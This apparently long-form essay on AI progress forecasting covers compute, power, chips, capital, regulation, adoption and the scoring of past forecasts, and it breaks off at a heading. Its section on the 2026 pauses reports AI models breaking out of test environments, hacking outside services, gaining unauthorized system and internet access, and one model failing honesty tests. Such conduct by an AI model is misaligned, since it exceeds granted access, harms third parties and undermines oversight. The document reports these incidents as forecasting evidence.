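He dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old and had a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years.

The answer depends on when the trend began. METR's faster trend started in early 2024, and the same formula gives it a 46% chance of ending within two years. Alexander also chose his three examples because the predictions of flattening failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. His main point still holds. Anyone who says AI will level off below a certain height needs a reason for that particular limit, beyond the general fact that exponentials end.

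He also says that understanding the process is better than any default rule. For AI, much of the process can be understood, because power stations, chip factories and loans leave records.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI calculated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and GPT-4 had used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

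| Constraint | Largest run possible in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, was likely to be feasible. Extrapolating the trend in training compute gives almost exactly the same figure. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

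Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend. Epoch AI has since published many separate measurements, several of which change the assessment of individual constraints.

### Power

The 2024 study estimated the power demand of a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but chips would be four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would halve the power needed, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200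 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 GW available for AI in 2030. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 GW. This supply only slightly exceeded demand, and the supply estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW. In a later paper, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute predicted that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

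Electricity is a difficult constraint mainly because of where and when a company needs it. At least 27 US power plants had a capacity above 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts probably already covered a significant part of existing plants' capacity. The newest plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. A company can get around a local shortage by training across several sites, or by paying for gas or solar plants three to five years ahead, though permits and grid rules can add to the wait.

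So far, companies have found power faster than the study assumed. Its figures imply about 10 GW for the largest AI company in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Even if OpenAI gets there a year or two late, it would still be ahead of the study's schedule, although its total also includes the computing that serves customers.

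Construction has sped up as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that projects would take longer as they grew, and projected that Meta's Hyperion site would be finished in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects completion in 2028, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) says that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

Growth at individual sites shows some signs of slowing. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's 1.04 GW to that level implies that power doubles about every 16 months instead of every ten. A rival that hasn't started building would have trouble finishing sooner, though Epoch AI's list of sites is incomplete. The slowdown may matter little if companies can train models across sites. Computing capacity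 at the largest site has also grown faster than its power use, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, because each new generation of chips performs more computation per watt.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside its processor to supply data fast enough. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch AI identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks in expanding chip production. It expected manufacturers to add enough capacity by 2030 for one training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip at the time), with a range from 20 million to 400 million. A significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, so manufacturers have to commit to it before they know future demand.

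AI chip production is growing fast, but more slowly than the computing power used to train frontier models. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can grow faster than chip production for a while if training runs last longer or if the leading companies take a bigger share of the world's chips.

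Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, they will be using all of it between mid-2029 and early 2030. They should reach their limit sooner, because Google, Meta and other companies also want chips. After that, the leading companies' compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

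Signs of scarcity have already appeared. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company without enough chips for both has to choose between serving customers and doing research, so a shortage could slow training well before the world runs out of chips.

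Supply can also jump. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. One or two quarters of scarcity are therefore weak evidence about 2030.

### Training data

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much text, and training it takes 100 times the compute. The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year if compute grows fivefold a year. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the web, which held about 500 trillion words of unique text, to grow by only 50% by 2030.

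The square root also explains why the range in the data row of the table of constraints is so wide. Epoch AI estimated that there could be between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion usable tokens, depending on quality, how many times a model can usefully train on the same text, and how much images and video help. That 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute.

A commenter on the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* is more pessimistic, writing that text may already be scarce for training with 2026 compute and will probably be very scarce for 2028–2030. But companies now rely less on collected text. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the later stages of training, often on artificial tasks, now use at least as much compute as the original training on human text. They think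 AI models may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks.

Such practice works best where a computer can check the attempt, so a data shortage may show up as uneven progress. METR and OpenAI have found roughly this pattern, which a single FLOP figure can't represent. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that self-improving AI might stall if methods for evaluating its work don't scale as quickly as the AI does.

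### Communication delays

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and share the results before the next step starts. A model's layers have to run in order, so a step has a minimum duration however many chips there are. If that minimum were one second, a nine-month run could fit about 24 million steps.

A company can fit more training into each step by enlarging the batch, but beyond the *critical batch size*, extra text improves the model less and less. Because each step also has a minimum duration, a run of fixed length can use only a limited amount of compute well. Epoch AI calls this limit the *latency wall* and puts it at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP.

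According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, training would hit a latency wall around 2 × 10^31 FLOP but become inefficient much earlier, beyond about 2 × 10^28, because chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-4's level in 2023, it reaches the lower figure in mid-2027 and the higher one in late 2031. Both limits are based on the kind of hardware available when the paper appeared, and faster connections or larger batches would raise them.

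The growing importance of reinforcement learning should also ease this constraint. A model can attempt thousands of tasks at once on separate machines, which need to exchange results less often than machines working on the same step. For the next few years, communication looks more like a problem engineers can reduce than a ceiling.

### Capital

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 15 GW site of 2030 would cost $750 billion. The 480 GW site of 2035 would cost $24 trillion, more than a fifth of current world output, so a lack of funding would almost certainly stop this trend before a lack of electricity did.

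The Information, which reports Huang's estimate, describes capital as already the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near future. It cites Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding that plan.

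Most of this debt, $34.5 billion, is for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, where Google has accepted part of the risk.

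This is good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can borrow several times its revenue, but weaker evidence that Broadcom and its partners can finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028, as they hope to. On the same terms, suppliers would have to back roughly $600 billion of debt, and lenders would have to believe the suppliers could pay. Smaller companies that rent out chips, whose executives made up The Information's panel, may also find borrowing harder than Anthropic does.

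The large cloud companies are already approaching the limit of what they can pay for out of income. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

Growth in compute becomes much harder to sustain later in the decade. Once the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if production does too. Chips provide about 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

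Compute can keep growing even when spending doesn't, though. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last year's chips make up about 60% of all those in use. If annual spending then stayed flat while chips kept improving at the same rate, total compute would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. The forum commenter who worried about text data similarly estimates that a burst bubble might leave as little as a third of the compute that optimists expect by 2031, when they forecast a 200- to 400-fold increase. A threefold shortfall is about one year's growth at the pace they expect.

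### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

A forecaster still has to convert slower growth in compute into later dates for AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with two equations:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute a company uses for experiments. The second equation is the research equation from the simulation models, with experiment compute as the only input. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas has to exactly offset the growth in experiment compute. This happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.

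Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. If the equations are right, each doubling of effective compute must therefore have lengthened the horizon by the same factor. Writing *g* for a growth rate in doublings per year, and assuming that training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, the result is

$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

where γ is the number of doublings in the horizon for each doubling of effective compute. Whitfill and his coauthors put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, the horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or every 6.8 months. That is close to the seven months METR originally found. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double. Halving compute growth halves horizon growth because it slows training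 and algorithmic progress together.

To test the claim about γ, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line across four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The horizon levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

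They then applied the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month is delayed by seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and even a 50% horizon of one week is delayed by seven years instead of two.

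The starting trend has changed since then. At METR's 131-day doubling time, time horizons would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month by mid-2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone. It could still delay year-long projects and high reliability.

The paper also assumes that more researchers, human or artificial, can't replace experiments. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more chips. Adding human staff to the equation changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI did all the research labour and the number of AI researchers grew with effective compute, horizons would eventually grow almost twice as fast as in the main model, given the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for the staff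 calculation. Halving compute growth would still halve that faster rate. Progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if λ/β were much higher.

### How far algorithms can replace hardware

Genewein and colleagues divide the yearly growth of effective compute, a factor of about 11, into three factors: 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from better algorithms. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still reduce the cost of a fixed AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At a factor of four, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

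This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace after spending stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress slows too, because it depends on experiments that need chips. For a horizon that doubles every seven months, freezing spending eventually lengthens the doubling time to about 11 months if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and to about 23 months if it slows along with compute.

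The evidence so far favours something in between. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold, so counting FLOP can seriously understate what the chips deliver. But this concerns running existing kinds of models efficiently, which is easier than building better ones. METR's more relevant finding is that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in training compute. The compute-only model doesn't predict this unless experiments sped up instead. METR also saw no major bottleneck for the following 12 months.

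But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly during that period. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute has risen fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody has yet seen how fast algorithms improve at a leading AI company whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

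## Decisions, rules and slow adoption

A company with plenty of chips can still slow down if its managers or a government decide that it should. Such decisions are harder to forecast than a shortage of power. Past projects show roughly how long a power station takes to build, and that time stays about the same whatever people predict about AI. But a few executives can halt a training run in an afternoon, and a governor can stop approvals one summer and lose an election that autumn. Forecasters have too few past cases to calculate how often such decisions occur. Decision-makers also see the charts and forecasts, so rapid progress may cause them to intervene.

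### What the 2026 pauses delayed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By 18 August that pause was over, but the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, along with many smaller jobs that it hadn't yet moved to more secure systems.

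If the hold on the largest run began right after the July incident, it had lasted at least two and a half weeks by 18 August. The actual delay by then was shorter if OpenAI hadn't planned to start the run until August.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that both resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI made that statement on 23 October. Anyone waiting for it to learn when the pause ended would by then have counted 33 days instead of 11.

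OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new version of Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. The delay to AI capability was probably smaller, because GPT-6.1 already existed inside the company and GPT-6.2 might have come out on the same day anyway.

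Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and internal tests briefly. The Russian news report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) adds that the company also stopped its high-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed external testing and most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better automatic detector. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking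 incidents*.

All this hardly changes a long-range forecast. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days would have lost only about a fifth of a doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so the pauses would be too small to see on its chart. METR also found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic over a period that includes these months.

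Pauses cause much more delay if they keep happening. A company that lost 25 days in every quarter would have a doubling time of 181 days instead of 131. That would add about a year to the 2.6-year wait for a horizon of one working year, whereas a single 25-day pause would add 25 days.

Permanent safeguards also delay progress. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If that applied to all of a company's compute, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work. A company that quadruples its compute every year would make up the loss in seven weeks and then progress at its old rate. OpenAI's security engineering may have set it back more than the monitoring does, since the company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from that work.

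However, OpenAI and Anthropic paused because their models had become good enough at hacking to do damage outside the laboratory. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and added monitoring for every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the summer's pause also covered training for future versions of Astra. If more capable models cause more such incidents, pauses will be most common in the scenarios where AI improves fastest.

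### Permits, markets and chips

Governments can interrupt a trend, as Texas recently did. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and paused new grid approvals until it was complete. The queue was an estimated 474 GW, almost the average output of all the power stations in the United States (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Companies can't have expected to build most of it. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

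The regulator resumed its reviews in mid-November, about eight weeks later. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a republished Texas Tribune story, reports that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects would affect local communities. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the whole audit as complete. The Tribune's account is more specific, and ERCOT doesn't plan to report its full findings until 10 December, so the return of environmental permits doesn't show that grid approvals have resumed.

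During the environmental pause, two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. On 3 November, Abbott unexpectedly lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. She takes office in January. A forecaster who assumed in August that the pause would last about four months had to allow by November for a pause of unknown length.

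Suppose a company plans to quadruple its compute in a year and expects a fifth of the new capacity to come from Texas sites that the pause holds up. It would end the year with 3.4 times its starting compute instead of four times, about six weeks behind schedule. It could reduce that delay by building in another state, though a national or international rule would be harder to avoid. Data centres take around two years to build, so an approval missed in 2026 mostly affects 2028.

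Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reports officials' warning that the order's pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast of electricity demand.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. It can also test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. CNA reports that European regulators were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents.

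The Act largely exempts research on a model before the developer puts it on the market. In RAND's three stages, the Commission can delay operational deployment in Europe much more easily than the existence of a capability. A company could keep a model off the European market and still use it to write code for the next one.

Chip export controls mostly affect who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed course several times. It tightened the limits in 2023, after Nvidia designed weaker chips that just met them. In April 2025 it required a licence for another such chip, the H20, and within months agreed to let Nvidia sell it. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

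When factories are already making as many chips as they can, chips that China can't buy are available to other buyers. Strict export controls may therefore delay Chinese developers by a lot while leaving the forecast date for the world's best model unchanged, or even making it slightly earlier. Forecasters need to specify whose AI they are forecasting before they can adjust for such a rule.

### Why adoption can take decades

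Even with no pause and no new law, most organisations take a long time to change how they work. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), estimated that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

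At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a shaft, and put them in cheaper, single-storey buildings. This required new buildings and managers who knew how to design them, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked.

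Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI may be as important as electricity but will spread only as fast as people and institutions change. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A laboratory can improve its methods every month, but a hospital that wants to use the result has to test it on its own patients, train its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and change its procedures.

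Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. When errors are this harmful, caution is sensible even with a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that counting users exaggerates adoption. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

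Sarma and colleagues list further reasons for delay, including a shortage of robots and factories, opposition from workers and the *productivity J-curve*. In a J-curve, measured productivity may stagnate or fall before it rises, because firms first spend time and money on reorganisation that doesn't yet produce anything.

Recent figures fit this account fairly well. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 3.6-fold. The share would reach 50% in a little under five years if it kept rising in a straight line, or in a little over three if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right. The surveys also count a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

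Even firms that use AI heavily don't get all of the gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. One possible explanation for the smaller rise in releases is Amdahl's law, the rule behind Kwa's forecasting model. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would produce 30% more releases. The shortfall in downloads suggests that demand for new software is also limited.

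### Where AI spreads faster than electricity did

Critics of the comparison with electricity point out that AI doesn't need new wiring. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for a power company and then buy motors. A firm today already has computers and an internet connection, so it can try a new model the day it is released, and the developer can improve the product for every customer at once. AI adoption therefore avoids the slowest physical part of electrification, but firms still have to reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests mainly on that.

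A sufficiently capable AI might also do some of that reorganisation itself. An AI that could take over a whole job, including its emails, meetings and judgement calls, would fit into an existing firm much as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that hospitals change slowly because somebody has to be accountable for the patient, and a more intelligent AI wouldn't remove that requirement. I find this persuasive for medicine and law, but much less persuasive for ordinary office work, where mistakes usually do little harm.

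The comparison with electricity is weakest inside the AI companies. Their researchers can use a new model without waiting for a customer or regulator to accept it, and nearly all their work is already on computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI put in less total effort than its human researchers. By early September, they were putting in 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher who used coding agents consumed more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. These figures measure effort and spending rather than results, and agents still rarely did high-level planning. Even so, this adoption is much faster than the Census figures show.

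Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to delay the feedback from AI to AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against a forecast that AI will transform employment by 2029, but their case is weak against a forecast that a laboratory will automate its own research by then. However, customers' payments help to fund the next data centre, so if firms adopt AI too slowly to justify the investment, progress in capability will eventually slow as well.

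### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast is *reflexive* when publishing it changes the thing it predicts. AI forecasts can be reflexive because they reach investors, governments and the companies that build AI, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather.

Investment can make an early forecast come true, as the chip industry's plans partly did for Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI are often those making the boldest claims about when it will arrive. Their forecasts justify the spending, which then makes the forecasts look credible. A forecaster who counts both the claims and the spending as evidence is partly counting the same belief twice. Some companies may not share that belief and may be spending only because they fear a rival will get there first.

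Forecasts can also prompt restraint, which would delay what they predict. The AI Futures Project used its November forecast of automated AI research in 2027 to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. thezvi doubts that 2027 is more likely than not, but agrees that collective action by companies or governments would delay it. Both reactions may have occurred in the Texas queue. Expectations of enormous demand for AI led companies to request connections for 474 GW, and the size of the queue gave the governor a reason to stop approving them.

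Simple arithmetic shows how a public forecast can defeat itself. Suppose a milestone would arrive in 24 months if nobody reacted, and governments add half a month of delay for every month by which the published forecast is shorter than 48. If *x* is the forecast in months, the actual wait is

$$T(x)=24+\tfrac{1}{2}(48-x)$$

If a forecaster publishes a figure of 24 months, which would be correct if nobody reacted, the forecast causes a 12-month delay and turns out to be wrong by a year. A forecast of 32 months would cause an eight-month delay and be exactly right. In practice nobody can calculate that higher figure, because nobody knows how strongly governments will react, or whether investors will react more strongly in the opposite direction.

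### When a slowdown doesn't refute a forecast

Many forecasters avoid this problem by making their forecasts conditional. The AI Futures Project's November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments impose such a slowdown and fully automated AI research doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition wasn't met.

Forecasters can also misuse the condition. OpenAI's 11-day pause was deliberate, and a forecaster who counted it as substantial could excuse almost any failed prediction. Defining the condition in advance would prevent this. One workable rule would void the forecast if leading companies stop frontier training for more than three months in total, and otherwise extend the deadline by the length of the pauses. Predictions for dates before the slowdown would still count, so a forecaster couldn't blame the pause for intermediate milestones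 that were already late.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to the people who might impose a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a government judge whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecast dates would change with different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

Someone who can't influence the decision, such as a pension fund or a student choosing a career, needs an unconditional forecast. To get one, the forecaster lists scenarios that don't overlap and together cover everything, estimates the probability of each, and adds up the results:

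$$P(A)=\sum_i P(S_i)\,P(A\mid S_i)$$

Here *A* is the event and *Sᵢ* are the scenarios. The following numbers are invented to show the method, with fully automated AI research as the event:

| Scenario | Probability | Event by end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substantial slowdown | 60% | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Slowdown of about a year | 25% | 20% | 65% | 85% |
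| Long international pause | 15% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| **Weighted total** | | **39%** | **66%** | **79%** |

Without a slowdown, the median date is in 2027. In the weighted forecast, the probability passes 50% in the second half of 2028. To find that date, the forecaster has to average the scenarios' probabilities for each date. Averaging their median dates doesn't work because the third scenario, in which the event is still unlikely by 2032, may not have one.

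Choosing the weights is harder than the arithmetic, because slowdowns are more likely when AI is progressing fast. Suppose the underlying pace is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without government intervention, the probability that AI automates its own research by 2028 would be 90% in the fast case and 30% in the slow one, or 60% on average. Now suppose that governments intervene 50% of the time in the fast case and 10% of the time in the slow one, and that intervention always prevents this automation by 2028. The overall chance of no intervention is then 70%.

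If the chance of automated research by 2028 without a slowdown is 60%, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%, multiplying them gives 42%, but the right answer here is 36%. A slowdown is more likely when progress is fast, so progress in the cases without one is slower than average, and their chance of automated research by 2028 is about 51% instead of 60%. A forecast of what would happen if nobody slowed AI down is therefore too high for the cases in which nobody does. To combine the two probabilities correctly, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress.

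## How forecasts have turned out

As of 2026, it is too early to score most well-known AI forecasts, such as a forecast that AI will automate its own research in 2027. The record so far consists mainly of forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues and similar quantities, made a few months to a few years ahead.

Revising a forecast is different from getting it wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Neither date has come, so neither forecast has been proved wrong. The dates that the AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised are also in the future, as is March 2027, the date *AI 2027* gave for a superhuman coder. Repeated revisions in one direction are still a bad sign, because a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to bring her date forward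 should bring it forward now.

### METR's seven-month doubling

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest model on its chart, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend from that model gives:

| Model | Released | Forecast at seven months per doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
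| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours |

Within a year, the measured horizon was almost four times the forecast. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, since even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above the forecast. Growth stayed roughly exponential, as forecast, but it was faster. A doubling time of four months, close to the rate since 2024, would have predicted about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and removed more than half of the error, measured in doublings. METR also changed its task set in January 2026, so the forecast and the results don't use exactly the same measure.

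Cotra had the later data, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her January forecast of the 50% horizon for the end of 2026 already looked clearly too conservative.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

*AI 2027* makes many numerical, dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. They concluded that the quantities they measured were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

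Their unit is a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The simplest way to calculate such a number is

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{months the scenario took to reach a level}}{\text{months reality took to reach it}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, which is 0.33 times the predicted pace. Lifland later reported that the pair had graded valuation at 44%, so they evidently used a different formula.

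The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Compute grew mostly as predicted, although Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

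The grade for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon depended on which prediction was the baseline. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original forecasting model in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve on the published graph.

The lowest grade, about 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. Most of the shortfall comes from a revised starting point. After METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down, the forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project says the grade is arguably unfairly harsh, because the speedup grew during 2025. But the error matters because the scenario relies on the size of the speedup as well as its growth.

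#### Which average to use

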